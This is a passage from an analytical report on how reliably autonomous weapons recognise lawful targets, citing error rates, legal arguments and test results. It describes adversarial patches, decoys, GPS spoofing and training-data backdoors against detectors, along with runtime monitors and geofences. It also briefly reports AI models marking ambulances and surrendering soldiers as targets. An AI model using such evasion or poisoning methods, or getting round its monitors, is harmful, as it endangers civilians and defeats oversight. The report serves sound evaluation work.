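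The same detector's flags would be right much more often in air defence. Suppose a radar is following 100 objects, or tracks, and 95 of them are hostile. With the same error rates, 99.7% of the detector's flags would be correct. The more pressing problem is that it would miss about five hostile tracks, any of which might hit the ship. A crew under missile attack therefore has good reason to lower the threshold, while a commander in the town has good reason to raise it or leave the weapon behind. A reviewer needs the false-alarm rate at the threshold commanders will actually use, and an estimate of how many civilians will be in the weapon's view.

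### Scores on military images

Public evidence on how well detectors perform on military images is limited, partly because armies release few images. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of attacks on training data, used a specially assembled set of 1,456 images to separate civilian cars, military lorries and tanks. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) used 1,700 drone images. By comparison, MS COCO, a standard civilian collection, has 328,000 images.

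*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more realistic tests. The European team tried eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 frames of unpublished footage showing people, cars, vans, tanks and other armoured vehicles. Drones filmed part of the footage over a French military site, and ground cameras filmed the rest in Norway. Trees or rain sometimes hid part of an object.

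The team scored the detectors by average precision, which combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right, across all confidence thresholds. A perfect detector would score 100%. A detection counts as right only if its box overlaps enough with the box a person drew around the object. With the usual requirement of 50% overlap, the best model scored 29.3%.

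The models scored much lower on small objects. On a stricter version of the measure, which averages results over several tighter overlap requirements, the best score was 58.9% for large objects and 8.1% for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. No model reached 10% on small objects filmed from the air, which is how most things would first appear to a searching drone.

The best detector did not necessarily miss 70% of the vehicles, because average precision also falls when a detector finds a tank but draws the box badly. Some boxes lost credit because they left out the gun barrel. The models had also not been trained on military footage. When the team trained them further on drone footage of Chinese cities, one of the better models improved from 17.5% to 27.1% on the aerial images but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on those taken from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on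 military images remains crucial, so a weapon developer who has such images should do better than this. But the test was easier than a weapon's task in one way, because it put tanks and vans into a single "vehicle" class and did not penalize a detector that could not tell them apart.

*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested whether vision-language models could name a military vehicle that was already in the picture. These models link images to words, so they can name things without special training. In clear views of 18 types of vehicle, the best model named 88.5% of the vehicles correctly.

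The researchers then covered more and more of each picture with grey bars, or with specks and streaks that imitated snow and rain. With about 80% covered, one model lost 22 percentage points of accuracy with the bars but 60 points with the artificial rain. A few large gaps between the bars leave whole parts of a vehicle visible, while rain breaks up the entire outline.

The team trained the final layer of one model on 16 pictures of each type of vehicle, and its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. Averaged over every amount of artificial snow, from none to complete cover, its accuracy works out at about 32%, compared with 30% before the training. A reviewer who saw only the scores on clear pictures would badly overrate the improvement. All 18 vehicle types were military, so the test could not measure how often a model would mistake a civilian lorry for a military one.

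Some of the highest scores come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, 2026) reports 98% accuracy in identifying fine details of targets in MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles. *SARChat-Bench-2M* (2025) tested 16 vision-language models on radar images, and most named the objects correctly more than 90% of the time. A weapon must also locate its target, and when an image contained several targets, most models could locate them only about 60% of the time.

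General-purpose models have improved quickly. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the best of 13 models scored only about 65% on one image set, and all 13 are now out of date. Much more capable models made the mistakes that Vals AI found in November 2026, such as marking ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. Those mistakes are also different from recognition errors, because a model can recognise an ambulance and still mark it.

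The best-known comparison with people concerns Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early use in Somalia, although it once detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. In test results made public in 2024, Maven's identifications were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 and that analysts still check the labels. The measures it cites concern speed and staffing, so they don't show how often the labels are right.

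### What a correct label leaves out

Even a perfect score on all these tests would not establish the legal status of a house, which depends on who is using it. Legal status can also depend on the enemy's plans, as when a bridge becomes a military objective because enemy forces are about to cross it. The ICRC points out that the attacker then has to work out what the enemy intends, from clues that vary too much to fit into a target profile.

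Fighters and civilians are hardest to tell apart in civil wars, where fighters may have no uniforms and civilians may carry guns for their own protection. Wood accepts that a machine probably could not distinguish them when nobody is fighting, but argues that human soldiers couldn't either. Under the law, both must treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian until that person takes a direct part in the fighting. Wood proposes that a weapon should check two visible things: whether someone is armed and, if so, whether that person is aiming at friendly troops or at people the law protects.

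This rule sets a very high threshold, so it would protect many civilians but also miss many lawful targets. Wood acknowledges that a lookout, a person directing mortar fire by mobile phone and someone carrying supplies to a combat unit may all be taking a direct part in hostilities without looking like it. An army that adopted his rule would have to accept leaving them alone. A commander who found the weapon useless against lookouts might be tempted to loosen the rule, which would bring back the false alarms.

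The two sides also disagree about how the law treats a foreseeable false alarm. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against enemy troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Wood thinks using the weapon this way might still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is important enough, no more discriminating weapon is available and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

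Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work in the building, and the attacker has to choose between a bomb that would kill everyone inside and an armed drone that looks for uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians. He argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the attacker may even be obliged to use it because it would kill fewer civilians.

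By Wood's numbers, the drone is clearly less harmful than the bomb. Critics can reply that the bomb kills a cleaner because she is near the target, while the drone selects the cleaner herself. Wood answers that the commander directs both weapons at the same building and that a machine has no intentions of its own. But his example also depends on nearly everyone in the building being a soldier and on the attacker already knowing how often the drone makes mistakes. If the drone searched the mostly civilian street outside, a larger share of the people it selected would be civilians, even with the same error rate. The argument supports using a well-tested weapon in a particular place, which is what Wood says he is defending, and a reviewer should ask for the error rates that he assumes.

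### Surrender and wounds

Sparrow sees two difficulties for a machine trying to recognise surrender. It must notice what people are doing, such as dropping their weapons, leaving cover and raising their hands, which is harder than noticing that they are soldiers. It must also understand what those actions mean in the circumstances, which he thinks requires recognising intentions. He doesn't consider this impossible in principle, since people can do it, but in 2015 he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

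Wood replies that the law requires less. It protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the person surrendering must make that intention clear, and nobody else has to guess it. A machine would only need to recognise a limited set of accepted signals, which Wood says machines can already do reliably.

He is right about the legal test, and that test makes the engineering problem smaller. His evidence on performance is weaker. His main example is a South Korean sentry gun said to recognise several signs of surrender, and he attributes that claim to others. One reason for doubt, given by the ICRC, is that a soldier who is putting down a rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to lift the rifle and fire. A person watching has the same problem for a moment, but can often use what happened in the minutes before.

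Soldiers sometimes surrender to machines. DroneXL (2026) reports that Russian troops near Kharkiv surrendered to Ukrainian drones and a ground robot, with no Ukrainian soldiers present. But when people are watching through the cameras, such a case tests whether they can recognise surrender, not whether the software can.

Wounded soldiers may give no signal. An unconscious soldier lies as still as a sniper, and one in great pain may move in ways not found in any training set. The law protects those who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, and Wood argues that whether someone should be recognized depends on the information an attacker can reasonably get. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look before he fires, while the pilot of a fast aircraft cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. By the same reasoning, it would require less of a weapon with simple sensors.

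Wood argues that poor sensors are no excuse, because they reduce the number of missions on which commanders may lawfully use the weapon. He adds that the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, so a weapon certain to kill every enemy combatant would be unlawful. Each weapon therefore needs either some means of recognising who is out of the fight or restrictions, such as a limit of one strike, that prevent it from attacking people it has already wounded. The ICRC similarly concludes that if a swarm repeatedly attacks the same group of soldiers and none of its weapons can recognise the wounded, users should expect some strikes to hit people who can no longer fight.

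### More sensors, more time and better models

Supporters of autonomous weapons have a reasonable reply to much of this. Wood argues that combining cameras with radar, sound and heat sensors can greatly reduce false alarms. In the town of 1,000 people, for example, suppose that three sensors examine each person, each with the original error rates and independent of the others, and that the weapon flags only people whom all three flag. It would still flag about 17 of the 20 fighters but only about one civilian in every eight such towns, so more than 99% of its flags would be right.

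This works only if the errors are independent. Suppose 10 of the 49 civilians flagged at first are carrying tools that register as rifles on all three sensors. The weapon will flag those 10 every time, and the share of correct flags will drop to about 63%. Looking three times with the same camera is likely to be worse than using three different sensors, because the same shadow or angle can cause the same error each time.

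Different sensors tend to make different mistakes about machines. A tractor may sound like a tank, but it doesn't have a tank's outline. Larger models also help. In one family of models that van Woerden and colleagues tested, the smallest was 70.5% accurate on clear pictures and the largest was 88.5% accurate. The largest also lost less accuracy when something hid part of the vehicle. A small drone may not have the computing power to run the largest models, but this limit will probably ease.

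For missiles, military radars and warships, the reply is convincing wherever civilian traffic is rare or easy to exclude. Their sensor readings are distinctive, the base rates are favourable and their legal status seldom changes, although the evidence comes more from decades of use than from published error rates. The reply is fairly convincing for tanks in open country, if the weapon gets a large, clear view of them before it attacks. The scores for small and partly hidden objects do not justify the same confidence at long range or in bad weather.

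In mixed traffic, better sensors can reduce confusion between types of vehicle but may not reveal who is using one. Watching for longer may help, for example if soldiers climb out. It can also show that someone who seemed to be holding a rifle is sweeping the floor with a broom. A machine that can risk waiting could follow Wood's cautious rule for longer than a frightened soldier would. This is a good argument, but the image tests described here did not measure how well any weapon follows such a rule.

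The evidence is weakest for people who are surrendering or wounded. Some researchers would rather make protected people easier to detect, and *A next generation protective emblem* (2024) proposes markings that would work across several sensor frequencies. Sparrow considered beacons for signalling surrender but doubted that they would entirely solve the problem. A soldier would need to have one and be able to switch it on, which an unconscious soldier could not do.

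## Deception, jamming and unfamiliar conditions

A detector's error rates hold only in conditions like those in which they were measured. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which it is used, and war causes it constantly. Snow blurs the outline of a tank, a shell tears off its turret, crews weld on cages to stop drones, and new types of vehicle arrive that were not in the training images. Developers also cannot photograph every farm machine and home-made trailer beforehand. An enemy will also change the scene on purpose.

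Detectors do not normally flag unfamiliar objects, and may still give them high confidence scores. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an American test from 2021. Testers first gave an experimental program data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle, then switched to a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was correct about 25% of the time, but its confidence scores implied 90%. If a weapon had relied on those scores, most of its mistakes could have passed a confidence threshold of 0.85.

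### Weather, place and camera angle

*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) isolates the effect of weather by testing detectors on computer-generated scenes that are identical except for the conditions. The detectors had to spot drones, as an air-defence weapon might. Snow lowered their average precision by 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on how closely the box they drew had to fit the drone. Rain lowered it less, and falling leaves made almost no difference. The paper attributes most of the loss to missed drones rather than false alarms, so snow would endanger the people being defended more than bystanders.

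Bad weather and changes in light can cause larger losses of accuracy. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) simulated snow, rain, fog and changes in light in aerial pictures of cars, and their detector's average precision fell from 56% to 34%. Project Maven's accuracy was also below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with about 60% overall, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times.

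A new place can affect a detector as much as new weather, because roads, vehicles and camera positions all change. Another team at TNO trained a detector on infrared drone images from three collections and tested it on two others. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reports an average precision of 50.8% on the collection that resembled the training images and 25.6% on the other, which was filmed from a much lower height. Detection is also harder because a vehicle's appearance in infrared depends partly on whether its engine has been running.

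*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, treats deception, jamming and unfamiliar conditions as data problems. An autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers used. Smoke makes the data incomplete, an old map makes them inaccurate, and a new camera angle makes them inconsistent with the developers' data. Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because commanders can be sure that some will happen but cannot foresee which.

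Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a company's 2020 video demonstration of its targeting software. The company boasted that the software could tell military from civilian vehicles, but in the video it marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for such an error if they know about it, but if it never appeared in testing, they have no reason to doubt the software until after the attack.

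### Decoys and camouflage

Decoys and camouflage change the scene before the sensor records it, so they can fool a weapon even if the rest of the system works as designed. An inflatable tank can look much the same to a camera as a real one, leading the weapon to waste a warhead on it. Netting and branches hide a real tank from the camera.

Camouflage already seriously limits automatic targeting in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. His company leaves the decision to strike to an operator.

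An evaluator can show trained people the images that fooled the model. If the people are also fooled, the problem lies in the scene more than in the model, and a different sensor may help. For example, a thermal camera may show that an inflatable tank has no hot engine, unless somebody has added a heater. A useful trial would include known numbers of decoys, hidden vehicles and civilian vehicles, and report the results for each, because a single accuracy score could hide the fact that a weapon that finds every exposed tank also attacks every decoy.

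### Patterns made to mislead a detector

An adversarial pattern exploits the features that a particular detector relies on. A person sees a car with an odd design on its roof, but the detector's confidence may drop below the threshold. The sensor records the scene correctly, and the error arises in the scoring. An evaluator would see confidence fall sharply for an object that is plainly visible to people, then recover when somebody removes the pattern. Similar methods can make a detector report an object that is not there. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) observe in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that until recently hardly anyone considered such deliberate attacks on autonomous weapons a serious possibility.

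Results from physical tests vary widely. Woo and Lee report on printed patterns placed on or around three real cars, with cameras about 40 to 60 metres above the ground. The attackers had full knowledge of the inner workings of the target, an older detector called YOLOv3. Its average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of normal, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern. Patterns on the car worked best outdoors, although those around it worked best in simulation. The table of outdoor results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be several years old.

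*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a stronger effect at a much smaller scale. The researchers covered a one-eighteenth-scale model car with printed camouflage and tested it at various angles and distances. The camouflage had success rates of 66% to 73% against three families of detector. A pattern designed for one type of car also worked on a sports car and a minibus.

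*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, September 2026) reports a test of whether printed decals on two model vehicles could defeat a detector. The team photographed the vehicles from above, at distances equivalent to about 21 to 49 metres at full size. None of the 21 attempts defeated the detector. One attempt from closer range succeeded, but the team had set that distance outside the test. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, and the comparable rate in simulation was 12%. The test therefore does not show that printing and photographing the decals weakened the attack.

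The decal seems to work much less well from farther away. In simulation, it defeated one image-labelling model in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up, but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Fine detail disappears as the camera moves away. Shrestha and colleagues also found that a pattern fitted to a single known picture always worked. But an enemy rarely knows in advance exactly what picture a drone will take, and a printable pattern meant for every vehicle and viewpoint worked on 42% of the same pictures.

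Part of the reported effect of specially designed patterns comes from covering the vehicle. In Woo and Lee's simulations, a random pattern on the roof lowered average precision from 56% to 20%, and a specially designed one lowered it to 6%. When Shrestha and colleagues attacked four detectors in simulation, an ordinary decal of the same size accounted for half to nine tenths of the apparent success. A reviewer should ask for a comparison with an ordinary covering, since an army can cover a roof without knowing anything about the model.

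The evidence supports treating these patterns as a real danger at short range, especially when they cover the whole vehicle and the enemy knows the detector, but it does not show that just any printed sticker will hide a tank from a drone high above it.

### Jammed and false navigation signals

A weapon that recognises its target correctly can still attack in the wrong place. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals that many weapons use to find their position, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Both affect the rule check, where the weapon compares its position with the permitted area. Satellites also supply the time, so if a rule ends the mission at 18:40, a false signal could make the weapon stop too early or too late.

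Jamming is usually easier to notice than spoofing because the receiver loses its signal, while a spoofed receiver may report a precise but false position and no fault. Evaluators can check whether the satellite position disagrees with other evidence, such as recorded speed and heading or landmarks in the camera's view. They also need to know what the weapon does when its satellite position is missing or false. If it keeps navigating from its last estimate, the error may grow until the weapon crosses a boundary that its software shows as still ahead.

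False positions can also come from sources other than satellites. Popular Science describes an imagined scout robot that gets its location from a mobile phone mast. An enemy feeds it false data, and it marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers. Jamming the radio link is a separate problem, because a weapon with an accurate position may still be unable to receive a stop order or send an operator a query about a doubtful target.

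### Tampering with training data

An enemy can also tamper with the training data before the weapon leaves its base. Many people handle these data, including those who collect, label and store the images and those who retrain the model. False labels can teach a detector to miss a type of vehicle or to mistake a civilian vehicle for it. A subtler attack creates a backdoor, which lets the detector behave normally until a particular feature appears in the scene. Weapons that learn after deployment would give an enemy another chance to interfere with their training.

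Tampering alters the detector itself, so the weapon can make the wrong attack even if every later step follows its rules. Crude tampering lowers test scores, but a backdoor may leave them unchanged because ordinary test images do not contain the feature that triggers it. Evaluators therefore need records of where the data came from and who changed them, a separate test set that the supplier never handled, and a fresh test after each retraining. None of these measures guarantees that evaluators will find a backdoor.

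Targeting data can be wrong without enemy interference. After a Tomahawk missile hit the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, killing at least 168 people, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the American military had set the coordinates using outdated intelligence. The evidence so far points to data that people supplied rather than a machine's choice of target. But an autonomous weapon that relied on the same old records to avoid schools would not have identified this one.

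### What the defences achieve and cost

A weapon with several kinds of sensor can detect a decoy that looks right but gives off the wrong heat. The benefit depends on how the weapon combines the sensors' readings. The table uses the earlier example of a town with 20 fighters and 980 civilians, and assumes three independent sensors that each flag 95% of fighters and 5% of civilians. In the last column, the enemy has hidden its fighters from one sensor.

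| Rule for flagging a person | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters flagged when hidden from one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sensors agree | 17 | Fewer than 1 | 0 |
| At least two agree | 20 | 7 | 18 |
| Any one is enough | 20 | 140 | 20 |

The strictest rule protects civilians best, but it lets the enemy escape by defeating a single sensor. The middle rule may be a reasonable compromise for vehicles in open country, but wrongly flagging seven civilians in one town is a serious harm. The sensors also may not fail independently. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), for example, concerns attacks on detectors that combine visible and infrared cameras.

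More varied training helps with unfamiliar places. Eker and colleagues converted ordinary colour photographs from the new collections into artificial infrared images and added them to the training data. Average precision rose from 50.8% to 60.1% on one collection and from 25.6% to 38.4% on the other, still below what training on real infrared images from those collections would give. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used artificial aerial images of a new region to improve accuracy by 4% to 23% over training on the original region alone. Both methods need some real pictures of the new area, which an army may not have.

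Training on hostile examples applies the same idea to deliberate attacks. GCSP's *Securing AI-based Security Systems* (2022), from a security policy centre in Geneva, strongly recommends this training but describes its use as ad hoc. The training prepares a detector best for attacks like those in the training set, and often makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, so it misses more targets at the same false-alarm rate. Neither Woo and Lee nor Shrestha and colleagues tested a defence against their patterns, so their results do not show how much this training would have helped. Other defences try to find the pattern and remove it. Woo and Lee cite a benchmark in which a defence's success at finding patterns was a poor predictor of whether the detector then found the object.

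A separate check for unfamiliar inputs can compare each image with the training data and reject those that differ too much. Researchers often judge such checks at a setting that accepts 95% of familiar images. A weapon using that setting would reject one in twenty ordinary targets, and probably more of the damaged or modified ones. The supplier should also measure what share of unfamiliar objects the check still accepts, using objects left out of development.

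Refusing to attack when uncertain is a simple rule, and it protects civilians if the weapon is uncertain in the cases it would get wrong. But in the town, the weapon missed half of the fighters at the highest confidence threshold. A higher threshold would have helped the Air Force's program much less, because the program assigned high confidence to its mistakes. An enemy can also prevent attacks by making everything look doubtful. Passing doubtful cases to an operator recovers some of the lost targets, but only while the radio link works.

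### How deception reaches civilians

Hiding military vehicles from an autonomous weapon can make it more likely to hit civilian ones. Suppose a detector flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles in a district, along with 49 civilian ones. If camouflage then hides nine of the 19, the share of flagged vehicles that are military falls from 28% to 17%. The detector flags no more civilian vehicles than before, but a drone that attacks the first flagged vehicle it meets is now more likely to hit one. Commanders may also be tempted to lower the detector's threshold to find the hidden vehicles, even though that could cause it to flag more civilian ones.

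Decoys draw fire, which may protect a village if they stand in an empty field nearby but endangers a family if they stand beside its house. The laws of war permit camouflage and decoys as ruses but forbid soldiers to kill or capture an enemy by pretending to be civilians or wounded. An army that breaks this rule makes attackers less willing to trust real signs that someone is protected.

False information from an autonomous system may lead to harm even when a person is in charge of the attack. Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that, because of spoofing or bad data, wrongly reports very few civilians in an area. Soldiers acting on the report would not necessarily know that it was faulty, and might not have time to check it.

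### When every weapon shares the same model

Suppose ten drones each have a one-in-ten chance of mistaking a certain bus for a launcher. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten make the mistake is one in ten billion. If they run the same model and see the bus from similar angles, that chance could be close to one in ten. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but drones that share a model are more likely to make them together.

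In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) warns that a fault shared by weapons of the same type could make many of them fail at once, and even attack friendly troops. He names hacking, enemy manipulation, unexpected surroundings and software errors as possible causes. An autonomous weapon might keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition, whereas an operator who must approve each attack has a chance to stop after the first mistake.

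Human forces can share errors too, for example when every unit receives the same outdated target list. Machines have the advantage that engineers can correct a known fault in every weapon with one update. But until they do, a deception that works on one weapon can work on the whole fleet. Using several different models would reduce this risk but require testing each one, and some patterns can still deceive more than one family of detector.

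### American tests against attack

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to measure these dangers under more realistic conditions. Its SABER programme is creating a team of attackers to test military AI. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a two-year plan that begins with unmanned ground vehicles and moves on to drones. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, argues that earlier work focused too much on the AI model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings that an enemy could also manipulate.

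According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each exercise will last at least seven days. The attackers will have to consider several sensors at once and will receive different amounts of information about the system. The exercises will include poisoned training data, and DARPA will measure how the attacks affect the decisions of the person supervising the machine. SABER will share its findings with the defending team, but developing better defences is outside its scope.

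Such tests are needed because the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems are "largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER* page. It adds that the attacks known from research have yet to be demonstrated in an operational setting. DARPA also reports Bastian's view that there is no well-developed way to check systems already in use for these weaknesses. The agency must approve any publication from SABER, and its public descriptions of the programme give no success rates for either side. A legislator asked to fund a weapon based on such testing would need to request the results from the department.

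## Keeping a weapon inside its limits

A weapon that carries one warhead, cannot leave an empty valley and shuts down at dusk can do little damage even if its detector is fooled. Such limits cap the damage from recognition errors, though they don't make recognition more accurate. Engineers can enforce some limits much more dependably than others, depending on what information the weapon needs to stay within them.

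| Limit | What the weapon checks | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | A counter, or simply how many warheads it carries | A fault in the counting software |
| Time | Its clock | A wrong setting or a false time signal |
| Altitude | Air pressure, or a radar echo from the ground | Changing weather, a faulty sensor |
| Area | Its estimated position | Drift, jamming, spoofing or a wrong map |
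| Only armoured vehicles | The detector's output | A tractor that scores as a tank |
| No civilians nearby | The detector's output | People who are hidden or look like something else |

Engineers can state the error of a clock or an altimeter in seconds or metres and check it before the mission. How reliably the weapon follows the rules about armour and civilians depends on the detector's error rate in the conditions on the day.

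Suppose a weapon must hold its fire whenever its detector finds a civilian within 100 metres, and the detector finds 95% of the civilians in view. It will miss a lone farmer one time in 20. If its errors are independent, it will almost always find at least one of ten people standing in the open, and the weapon will hold its fire. If those ten people are in a cellar, the detector can't see them, so they won't stop the attack. A programmer can guarantee that the weapon holds fire when the detector reports a civilian, but not that the area is free of civilians when it reports none.

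Measurable limits can fail too. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their computer systems when they crossed the international date line. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. A reviewer should therefore ask whether testers have run the weapon across its boundaries and past its deadlines, as well as within them.

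### Boundaries, timers and stop orders

A weapon enforces a geographic limit, often called a geofence, by comparing its estimated position with a boundary in its memory. The boundary may restrict where the weapon flies, where it searches or what it hits. A drone that never leaves its area could still fire a missile at something outside, and fragments from a strike just inside the boundary can kill people beyond it. The approval documents should state which of these restrictions the software enforces and how much margin it leaves for blast and fragments.

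Time limits are easier to enforce. Even a cheap quartz clock drifts by no more than a few seconds a day, so a weapon with its own clock can end its mission on time without satellites or a radio. Designers still have to decide what the weapon does then. A drone with enough fuel can fly home, but a loitering munition that cannot return needs a safe place to land, crash or destroy itself.

Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless by using up a part it cannot work without, usually a battery. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. It also requires a self-deactivating backup, so that no more than one in 1,000 mines still works after 120 days. If only 90% destroy themselves, the backup has to disable 99% of the rest. That is demanding, but a battery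 runs down without needing a signal or a sensor.

A stop order has to reach the weapon by a signal, so if the weapon carries on until it receives one, jamming can prevent operators from stopping it. If it needs regular permission to continue, jamming makes it stop, which protects people on the ground but also lets the enemy switch it off. An army that expects heavy jamming will be tempted to build weapons that carry on without a signal, even though its stop orders are then least likely to get through. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, which the United States quotes, requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. Even with a working link, deactivating the weapon is too late once it has released a bomb.

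### How a runtime monitor takes over

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that watches a system in operation and blocks or overrides actions outside set limits. The Air Force system that pulls aircraft away from the ground, which the United States cited in Geneva, is a well-documented example. Its name is Auto GCAS, for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain how it works on the F-16 fighter:

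1. The system tracks the aircraft's motion and compares its position with a stored map of the terrain.
2. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery now.
3. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
4. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the terrain.

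Auto GCAS predicts whether the aircraft could still recover, so a pilot may dive steeply at a hillside until waiting any longer would make a safe recovery impossible. Only then does the system take over. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, was shouting for the student to recover when Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

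The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of accidents in which an F-16 flies into the ground while under control. This is strong evidence that a monitor can enforce a physical limit in real operations, at least where engineers have mapped the limit well and the right response is always to climb.

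Auto GCAS follows a published design called Simplex, which has four parts. A primary controller does the main job and can be a pilot or a neural network that nobody can fully verify. A backup controller keeps a simple, safe response ready. A monitor checks whether the system is about to cross a limit, and a switch selects which controller's commands reach the machine. Because the monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works, engineers can replace the neural network without verifying the monitor again.

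The monitor is also small enough that engineers can realistically check every line. Scharre reports that rigorous testing has in some cases reduced software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. Even at the lower rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain about 2,000 errors, while a monitor of 5,000 lines would contain half an error on average.

A weapon needs its own version of the pull-up. The obvious choice is to withhold fire, as the ethical governor did when an attack was forbidden. Finding a safe way to stop moving is harder. A drone that hovers can stop and land, but a fixed-wing drone can only circle until its fuel runs out.

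Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If separate monitors enforce the two limits, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the geofence in the process. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that stays within both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. For a weapon near a border or a hospital, a reviewer should ask which limit takes priority and what the weapon may do while it is outside a limit.

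The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing crashes third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order made sense, since one pilot predicted that a single false activation would lead pilots to turn the system off. Test pilots helped set the timing by flying at the ground and pulling up when they felt they had to. The developers then made the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. A monitor on a weapon should usually be much quicker to intervene, because an unnecessary refusal to fire often means only a missed target. But commanders who lose many targets this way may also turn the monitor off, so the reviewer needs to know who can do that.

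### What a formal proof covers

A test checks the cases that testers thought of, while a formal proof shows mathematically that a model of the system obeys a rule in every case the model allows. When engineers verify a monitor, they usually try to prove that a system that starts in a safe state will always stay in one.

A state is safe only if the machine can still avoid breaking its rules later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer brake in time.

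A drone flying straight at a boundary at speed *v*, with a braking rate of *a*, needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. At twice the speed, it is 160 metres. The monitor lets the drone fly freely while the boundary is farther away than its stopping distance, and brakes when the two distances are equal, so that the drone stops exactly at the line. If the monitor checks ten times a second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second can travel two metres between checks, so the monitor has to add two metres to the stopping distance.

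This short proof covers every possible output of the neural network that steers the drone, which no amount of testing could do. It also assumes several things about the world:

- **Braking:** the drone really can slow down at 5 metres per second squared. If damage or a tailwind reduces that to 4, it needs 50 metres and overshoots the line by 10.
- **Sensors:** the speed and the distance to the boundary are correct.
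- **Software:** the program matches the mathematics and runs on time, and every command to the motors passes through the monitor.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. Engineers can partly address this by proving that the drone will obey the rule under every disturbance up to a stated size, such as any wind below 15 metres per second. The drone then needs a larger margin, and the proof no longer applies when the wind blows harder. A supplier who advertises a "provably safe" weapon should be able to state these bounds and explain what the weapon does when it detects conditions outside them.

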